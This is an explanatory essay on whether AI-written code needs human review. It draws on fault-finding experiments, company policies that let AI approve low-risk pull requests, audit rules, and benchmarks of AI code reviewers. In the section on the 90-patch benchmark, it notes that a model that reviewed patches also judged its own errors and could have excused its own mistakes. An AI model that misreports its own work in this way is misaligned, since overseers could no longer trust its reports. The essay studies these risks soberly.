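| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants missed 28 of 140 faults in AI-generated code and 16 of 140 in code they wrote themselves. In code they had not seen before, they missed a third of the faults, took much longer, and more often marked correct code as faulty.

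For the statistical tests, Oertel and colleagues combined speed and success into one measure, the seconds a participant needed per fault found. They modelled it as

$$\log t_{ic} = \mu + \beta_c + \gamma^{\top} x_{ic} + u_i,$$

where $t_{ic}$ is the time per fault for participant $i$ in condition $c$, and $\beta_c$ is the effect of the condition. The term $x_{ic}$ covers the task, its position in the session and the participant's experience and skills, and $u_i$ is the participant's general speed. The difference between self-written and generated code was −0.245. Since $e^{-0.245}$ is about 0.78, people needed 21.7% less time per fault in their own code (p = 0.043), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. They needed 52.3% less time in generated code than in unseen code (p < 0.001), with an interval from about 40% to 62%.

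It is well supported that developers do better with generated code than with unseen code, but the further advantage of having written the code themselves could be very small. The researchers did not report a separate test of the share of faults found, so the gap in that share between 88.5% and 80% might be due to chance.

After the search, the researchers asked participants whether they had found each fault because they remembered the original code. Participants said so for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in generated code. Leaving out the faults found from memory, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that participants found about 76% of the remaining faults in their own code and 72% in generated code, close to the 67% in unseen code. This is only a guide, because the remembered faults may have been easier to find, but it suggests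 that memory explains most of the differences in the share of faults found.

Memory helps a developer find a fault only if the code was right when they first saw it. The experimenter changed working code after participants had seen it, so a participant could notice that a line had changed. In a real patch, the model usually makes the mistake before the submitter first sees the code. A developer who remembers "fewer than 2" from the first version of the ratings patch will find nothing odd about it later. The submitter's advantage over an outsider may therefore be smaller for real defects than for inserted ones.

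### Heavy reliance on the model

In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues found that participants who had relied heavily on the model took more time per fault, as did those who had copied much of the task description into their prompts. Participants who had done both took longer than the two separate effects would predict. The researchers measured reliance by the share of lines in the final solution that came from the model's answers. They treated copying as a sign of low engagement, assuming that people who put the task in their own words had thought about it more.

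This doesn't prove that copying caused the loss, because people who struggle with programming may both copy more and find fewer faults. The analysis had only one observation per participant, and it unexpectedly found that those who rated themselves more proficient with language models were slower. But the interviews fit the result. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

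Participants could partly judge what they didn't understand. After writing the programs, 12 of 33 rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of the generated code, 18 rated both the same, and 3 rated the generated code higher. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault. A submitter's statement that they understand a patch is therefore some evidence that they do, at least when, as in the experiment, they have no reason to exaggerate because no patch depends on the answer.

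### The submitter compared with an outside reviewer

On these figures, submitters who reread the generated code found more faults than reviewers new to it, in less time and with fewer false alarms. It therefore makes sense for a project to require submitters to review AI-written code before anyone else does. But submitters still missed one fault in five after being warned that there were faults, so their review is not enough of a safeguard alone.

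The "unseen" condition also differs from real review because the participants knew only the task description and had no wider project to draw on. A maintainer who has looked after the ratings page for years may know that many products have exactly one rating, even without having seen the patch before. The submitter may be new to the code. In such cases, the maintainer could easily be the better reviewer.

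An outside reviewer also brings independence, which this experiment did not measure. As with the two approvals considered earlier, the benefit depends on whether both people miss the same faults. Suppose the submitter misses 20% of the faults and the reviewer misses 33%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

$$0.20 \times 0.33 \approx 0.07.$$

If everyone misses the faults that the submitter misses, it stays at 20%. Each participant searched alone, so the results don't show where between these figures a real pair of readers would fall.

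The submitter may have blind spots that a reviewer doesn't share. The submitter chose the prompt, so any misunderstanding in it will affect both the code and their idea of what the code should do. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that software testers tend to design tests that confirm the expected behaviour instead of tests that could reveal failures. For the ratings patch, this would mean testing products with no ratings but not those with a single rating.

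The experiment could not show this problem because the experimenter inserted the faults by making a few set kinds of change to working code, so they did not come from participants' own misunderstandings of the task. The results therefore probably overstate how well people find faults in their own code, whether they wrote or generated it. How much they overstate it is unclear, since experiments with essays have given mixed results on whether people overlook more errors in their own writing than in other people's. A reviewer who reads the submitter's explanation first can also adopt the same assumptions and lose their independence.

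### Limits of the experiment

The 80% is not an estimate of the detection rate for signed patches. Every program contained faults and participants knew this, so the experiment did not measure how often people reject correct code. The methods were short enough to read in a few minutes, and participants looked for faults in the same session as they programmed. Three participants saw little or no difference in understanding for tasks this small but expected the difference to grow with task size. A submitter who has to answer for a patch several months later will also remember less of it.

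The model also matters. Participants used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants who had to correct its code had a reason to read it. A stronger model would often have given them a working answer at once, which might have left them understanding less. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model's code might also match developers' expectations better and so be easier to follow.

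Participants took 14 min 31 s on average to program with the model and 24 min 41 s without it, and the later search for faults took only half a minute longer for generated code. A developer could therefore spend several extra minutes studying the generated code and still finish sooner, but the screen recordings showed no sign that participants did this. About as many participants ran the tests for generated code as for their own.

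### Whether an agent's code is closer to generated or unseen code

The participants in this experiment moved code from a chat window into their program themselves, whereas a coding agent edits the files directly. In the most direct comparison, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025, *Code with Me or for Me?*) had 20 students work on realistic programming tasks with both GitHub Copilot, which offered suggestions and a chat window, and an agent called OpenHands. The students solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot, but 55% of them said they understood Copilot's output better. That preference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and none of the students had used an agent before. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why, which an outside reviewer would also have to ask.

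In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested students' understanding and also asked them to rate it. The 54 computer science students built a browser version of a tic-tac-toe variant played on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their files, and they could accept or reject each change. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own programs, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

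| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between two snippets would give 50%, so the agent's users barely recognised their own programs. Part of this gap may come from the test, because a language model wrote the false snippets. Chatbot users often had to tell their own style from a model's, while agent users had to tell one model's code from another's. The gap on the purpose of a snippet is harder to explain this way and more worrying for sign-off.

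But the agent's users predicted the effect of a change as well as the chatbot's users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a program behaves, even if it doesn't teach them how the code works. If the second explanation is right, a submitter could notice that a page shows the wrong rating but would have trouble finding the line of code that causes it.

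The model that Oertel and colleagues used wrote whole solutions, but the chatbot in this experiment would not. The table's comparison is therefore closer to one between generated and self-written code than to one between agents and the kind of chat they used. The loss looks larger here than in their experiment, although the two used different tests.

Reviewing the agent's changes did not bring students up to the chatbot group's average on the questions. The six students who sometimes let changes through just by sending their next prompt averaged 62%. The seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, but they had also known more about web programming beforehand. Most prompts (79%) copied the game's requirements, a habit that went with slower fault-finding in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues.

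The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, because their better starting code roughly offset their weaker understanding of it. A submitter may therefore be able to make the changes a reviewer asks for without knowing the patch well.

Delegating code to AI can also affect what a submitter knows when working on later patches. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to solve two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. All of them took a 27-point quiz on the library immediately afterwards, without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with the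 assistant and 67% without it, a slightly larger gap.

The difference was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill most useful for checking a model's work. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one for developers with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned what to look for by resolving these errors. Five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues similarly said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to search.

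Some ways of using the assistant seemed to preserve learning. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are too small to show that asking questions raised the scores, and more curious or more capable developers may ask more questions. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so typing the code out is apparently not enough to learn it.

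Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss of understanding than chat, because agents require even less participation, but they did not test agents. Not every experiment has found a loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program, first without Copilot and then with it. Copilot made them faster and helped them pass more tests, but did not measurably change their understanding of the program. However, everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour of work on the same program, so familiarity with the program could have hidden a loss. After writing code, students with better understanding went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others.

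No experiment has yet used an agent's code in the same fault-finding test, so any answer has to be inferred from the existing conditions. In the "generated" condition, participants wrote prompts, put the answers into their program, and worked on the code until it passed the tests. In the "unseen" condition, they had only read what the program should do. A developer who passes a bug report to an agent, sees the tests pass and opens a pull request has done little more than read a description. Until they study the patch, it is probably closer to unseen code for them, and their sign-off doesn't add a review by someone who knows the code. If they do study it, they start with about as little knowledge of the code as an outside reviewer, and they still have the assumptions that went into the prompt.

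## Companies that replace human approval with automated review

If the submitter hasn't studied an agent's patch, catching problems depends almost entirely on the person who approves it. Several companies have concluded that human approval adds little to routine changes and now let an AI system approve them. Agents are also the only reviewers of many pull requests on GitHub, but often just because nobody else commented. These companies have made AI approval a policy, which they have to justify to auditors.

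### What auditors ask for

Companies that handle other businesses' data often pay an accounting firm to examine their controls and write a SOC 2 report, which they can show to customers. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, sets the criteria. Criterion CC8.1, which Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* quotes, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software, among other steps. The criterion doesn't mention a human reviewer or require a person to approve each change separately.

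The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which describe what suitable controls usually look like. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the revised points call for separating duties so that nobody approves or tests their own work. But a company doesn't have to address every point. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the company and its auditor determine whether its controls materially meet the criteria. A company therefore needs a convincing way to stop people from approving their own patches, but it can argue that an AI reviewer is one.

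Audit evidence consists mostly of records. The customer service company Intercom keeps a record of the review comments, approval decision, test results and merge for every patch that its AI approves. Intercom argues in *AI is approving our pull requests* that an auditor expects the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved the change. It consulted its auditors, Schellman, before expanding the system. Mirage agreed on its policy with a different firm, Richey May, and has its AI reviewer submit a formal GitHub review because a comment alone would not count as an approval.

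These accounts come from the companies, not their auditors, and practice still seems unsettled. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance software company Vanta, a user asks whether anyone has passed an audit without a human reviewer, and how to stop Vanta's automatic test from flagging every merge that lacks one as an exception. Even an audit that accepts the records only confirms that the company followed its process, and doesn't measure how many defects the automated reviewer misses.

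Companies that handle payment cards face more specific rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires them to review all custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The review may be manual, automated or both, according to WithPCI's reprint of the requirement, *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*. Only companies that review code manually must also meet the stricter clause 6.2.3.1, as numbered in the reprint, which requires a reviewer who knows about secure coding and did not write the code, as well as management approval before release.

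A company that relies on automated review alone can therefore avoid the rule about who reviews the code, but it still needs approval for every production change. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* lists a reason and description, the security impact, tests, and documented approval by "authorized parties", without specifying whether software could be an authorized party. These rules also focus on security, so the faulty ratings patch from the web shop could satisfy all of them.

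### Mirage's list of risky files

Mirage, a software company, wrote in May 2026 that it no longer required human review on most pull requests. Its engineers were producing 146% more code changes than a year earlier, adjusted for headcount, and patches were waiting for approval.

Mirage treats a patch as low-risk unless it changes a file on the company's high-risk list. The list covers infrastructure, login and identity services, encryption, database changes, the separation of customers' data, and third-party dependencies. If a patch changes any of these files, a person other than the author must approve the whole pull request.

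For low-risk patches, Anthropic's Claude Opus reads the changed lines, comments on anything suspicious and recommends approval or changes. A separate program turns this recommendation into a formal review. It treats anything other than a clear approval as a request for changes, including "Conditionally Approve". The patch can merge once nothing blocks it.

Every week, someone at Mirage reviews all the merges that the AI approved, and the company uses any gaps they find to improve the automation. This review can reveal a recurring mistake, but customers may already have used a faulty patch for several days. A week's worth of patches is also a lot to read, and according to guidance reprinted by WithPCI, code review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code at a time.

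Fixed rules about files are easy to audit, and a misleading description can't change the result. But a file's location doesn't show what a change to it does. Such rules would probably not cover a page that displays product ratings, so only the AI reviewer would see the "fewer than 2" before customers did.

### Camunda's narrower exemption

At Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, *Code Reviews* requires a second person to review every pull request unless the change is low-risk and an AI has already reviewed it. Low-risk changes include documentation, configuration, internal tools, simple fixes to build and release scripts, and corrections of errors and typos. A second person must review all other changes, especially those that affect production or business logic.

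The default matters for changes that nobody anticipated when writing the policy. At Mirage, an unlisted file goes to the AI reviewer, while at Camunda, an unlisted kind of change goes to a person. The table applies both policies to four changes.

| Change | Mirage | Camunda |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | AI review is enough | AI review is enough |
| Simple fix to a build script | A person must approve | AI review is enough |
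| New database structure | A person must approve | A person must approve |
| The ratings patch | AI review is probably enough | A person must approve |

The two companies disagree about build scripts. Mirage's caution is justified because these scripts run the checks that determine whether a patch can merge, so an error in them could disable the review process.

Camunda's categories are also open to interpretation. A developer in a hurry could describe the ratings patch as correcting an error, even though it changes what customers see. The policy's last sentence would still require a second person, but only if the developer recognises that the patch affects business logic.

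### Results at companies that skip human review

In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company Vercel describes how a language model now labels each patch in one of its largest repositories as high or low risk. High-risk patches, such as those affecting payments, security or stored data, need a person's approval. The system approves low-risk patches automatically, based on the type of change and without establishing that the code is correct. Before Vercel introduced this system, people had approved more than half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

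Vercel merged 671 low-risk patches without human review and reverted none. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk patches that people did review. The company correctly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but there were too few reverts to detect a small difference. Vercel also didn't assign patches to the two groups at random. Review was optional for low-risk patches, and developers may have requested it for the patches they were least sure about.

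A count of reverts also leaves out any fault that nobody notices. Still, Vercel's figures suggest that the reviews it dropped had rarely prevented a revert. The one rollback in the experiment that involved an incident was of a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. It reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. But these rates compare changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and developers may give AI the easier tasks. In a more relevant pilot, the AI approved over 100 pull requests and the company reverted none, though that is a small number.

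Meta's much larger system, RADAR, had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). RADAR first excludes certain code, including code covered by US financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. For most human-written patches, only the 5% with the lowest estimated risk can qualify. For some automated sources with a good record, the lowest-risk 50% can qualify. A language model then reviews the remaining changes, which pass only if its confidence that they are safe is at least 8 out of 10.

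At Meta, changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of this difference must come from how changes are selected for RADAR review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes contain 6 of them and the other 900 contain 4. The incident rate is then 6% for flagged changes and 0.44% for the rest, a 13.5-fold difference from selection alone.

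The figures therefore show that Meta can identify changes that rarely cause trouble, but not how well its AI reviewer detects faulty patches. Measuring that requires testing AI reviewers on patches whose quality someone has established independently.

### AI reviewers tested on 90 plausible patches

In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang ran such a test for their paper *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). They gave AI reviewers 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests. The reviewers saw the bug report and the code, and could write and run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

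The researchers first labelled a patch as wrong if it failed the strengthened SWE-ABS tests, which gave 60 wrong and 30 correct patches. After collecting the reviews, they rechecked every label and changed 11. They relabelled eight wrong patches as correct, mostly because the failing test demanded a detail that the bug report didn't specify. They relabelled three correct patches as wrong because they failed on an input that the official fix handles. That left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

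Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three settings of "effort", which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
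| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Raising the effort level helped more than changing the model. Going from low to high effort stopped 12 more wrong patches with Opus, 9 with Sonnet and 15 with Haiku. At high effort, the best and worst models differed by only three patches. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. But results varied far more between patches than between models or effort levels, which suggests that some defects are hard for all three models to recognise.

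Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. By the formula used for the Amsterdam students, Opus at high effort multiplied the odds that a patch was wrong by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f} = \frac{25/55}{33/35} \approx 0.48.$$

The students' factor was 0.45, so the two filters were about equally strong, but the students rejected 76% of the correct patches and Opus only 6%. The comparison is rough because the students saw different patches and couldn't run tests. If one in six patches is wrong before review, about one in eleven of those Opus approves is wrong. Opus's result depends on the corrected labels. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 33 of 60 wrong patches and rejected 5 of 30 correct ones, for a weaker factor of 0.66.

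Some of the accepted patches perhaps should not count as wrong. In a later analysis, a model judged that the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of those 6 and 17 of the 32. However, a bug report rarely lists everything that must stay the same. The customer who reported the crash on the ratings page said nothing about products with one rating, but the shop would object to showing them as 0.

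Across all nine settings, Shen and colleagues counted 290 acceptances of wrong patches, and in 111 of these the reviewer's own feedback named the defect. A system that acts only on the verdict discards these warnings. A company could instead send a patch to a person whenever the AI reviewer mentions a specific fault in how the code works, though this would also delay some correct patches.

Django is a favourable test in one respect, because the models have probably seen much of its code in training. Asked to write the official fixes from the bug reports alone, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't appear in the reports. This didn't help it review patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches whose official fix it could fully recall, and 31% of those whose fix it recalled only in part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered,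 or those patches may have been harder to judge.

Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check code, and Shen develops that software. They disclose this interest, and their main finding, that no setting was a strong safeguard, doesn't favour the product. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, which is more worrying. It also judged which behaviour the bug reports required, so it could have excused its own mistakes, and no person checked that judgement. The main comparisons for Opus are more reliable, because the researchers had registered them publicly before the reviews began and they hold under both sets of labels.

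### OpenAI's code critic and its successors

Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had compared AI and human reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model to score critiques, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

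Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries. The researchers accept that other people could have beaten the models.

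CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who used it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones. This is a good argument for combining human and model review, but it doesn't show that a model can approve patches by itself. The tests used code with known bugs, so they couldn't measure how often a critic would wrongly reject a correct program. The code was also written in response to single requests, whereas a patch has to work with the rest of a project.

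OpenAI has since built an automated reviewer for real projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, which helped it find more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms. It checks every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. When it comments on a pull request, the author changes the code about half the time.

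Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let this reviewer miss some bugs so that developers wouldn't get annoyed and turn it off. In slightly simplified notation, they want it to report a suspected bug only if

$$P S - V - (1-P)F > 0,$$

where $P$ is the chance that the suspicion is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct report saves, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an automated reviewer estimates a 10% chance of a bug, checking takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 10 minutes in lost patience. If a human reviewer would probably catch the bug later anyway, reporting it might save only 60 minutes. The expected benefit of reporting it is then 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the automated reviewer should not report it. If nobody else will check the code and the bug would take up 600 minutes in production, the expected benefit is 60 − 5 −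 9 = 46 minutes, so it should. A reviewer tuned to assist people will therefore leave out warnings that matter when it is the only reviewer, and a company that treats the absence of warnings as approval would have to tune it differently. Trębacz and colleagues warn against taking a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Shared blind spots

In OpenAI's system, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. When tested on a set of known bugs, the reviewer found fewer of those in AI-written code than of those in human-written code. This may be because the model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes, but the bugs in the AI-written code may also have been harder to find.

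*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why such a pair could fail together. Two models from the same family have similar training, so they may miss the same faults. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. In the ratings case, a model that writes "fewer than 2" as a test for missing data may also accept that test when reviewing.

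A model may also be biased towards its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated the correctness of patches from 0 to 10 and gave their own patches higher ratings than identical patches attributed to other models. In some settings, the cause may be a preference for a certain style of code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's, but mostly because it favored code with written documentation. After the researchers removed such differences in style, no significant preference remained. Companies can reduce both problems by not telling the reviewer who wrote the patch and by putting all code into a standard format before review.

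Neither step would remove blind spots that come from training, so a company might use a model from another developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts written by a Claude model, a third of them code. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer.

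Song also found problems in the data. He excluded one run in which most of the findings appeared word for word in the program that had written the result files, and he could not verify the other records for the same-model reviews. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for mixing models. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of more accurate models overlapped more.

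### Scarce attention and the need for an accountable person

The best argument for exempting low-risk changes from human approval is that it gives people more time to review the riskier ones, which most need a senior engineer's attention. After Vercel's change, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. Large high-risk patches waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But extra time doesn't guarantee careful reading. People still approved about 12% of high-risk patches with hardly any review, almost the same share as before.

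There are reasons to keep a person involved besides finding bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should keep the key decisions so that someone exercises judgement, answers for the result and understands the code. Intercom still holds the engineer who ships a change accountable, and requires them to watch it go live and be ready to reverse it. This makes it clear whom to call when something breaks, but if an agent wrote the patch and an AI approved it, the engineer may never have read it closely.

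The strength of each argument depends on the change. A wrong word on a help page does little harm, and anyone can correct it without knowing the code's history. The ratings patch has wider effects and is hard to notice, and the AI reviewers in the Django experiment accepted nearly half or more of the wrong patches. The evidence therefore supports Camunda's short list of exemptions better than a rule that exempts everything outside a list of sensitive files.

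Whoever writes such a list approves a whole class of future patches without seeing them, so a company should record that person's name and reasons as carefully as it would for a single patch. Mirage partly does this by treating its own list as a high-risk file, so a second person must approve every change to it.
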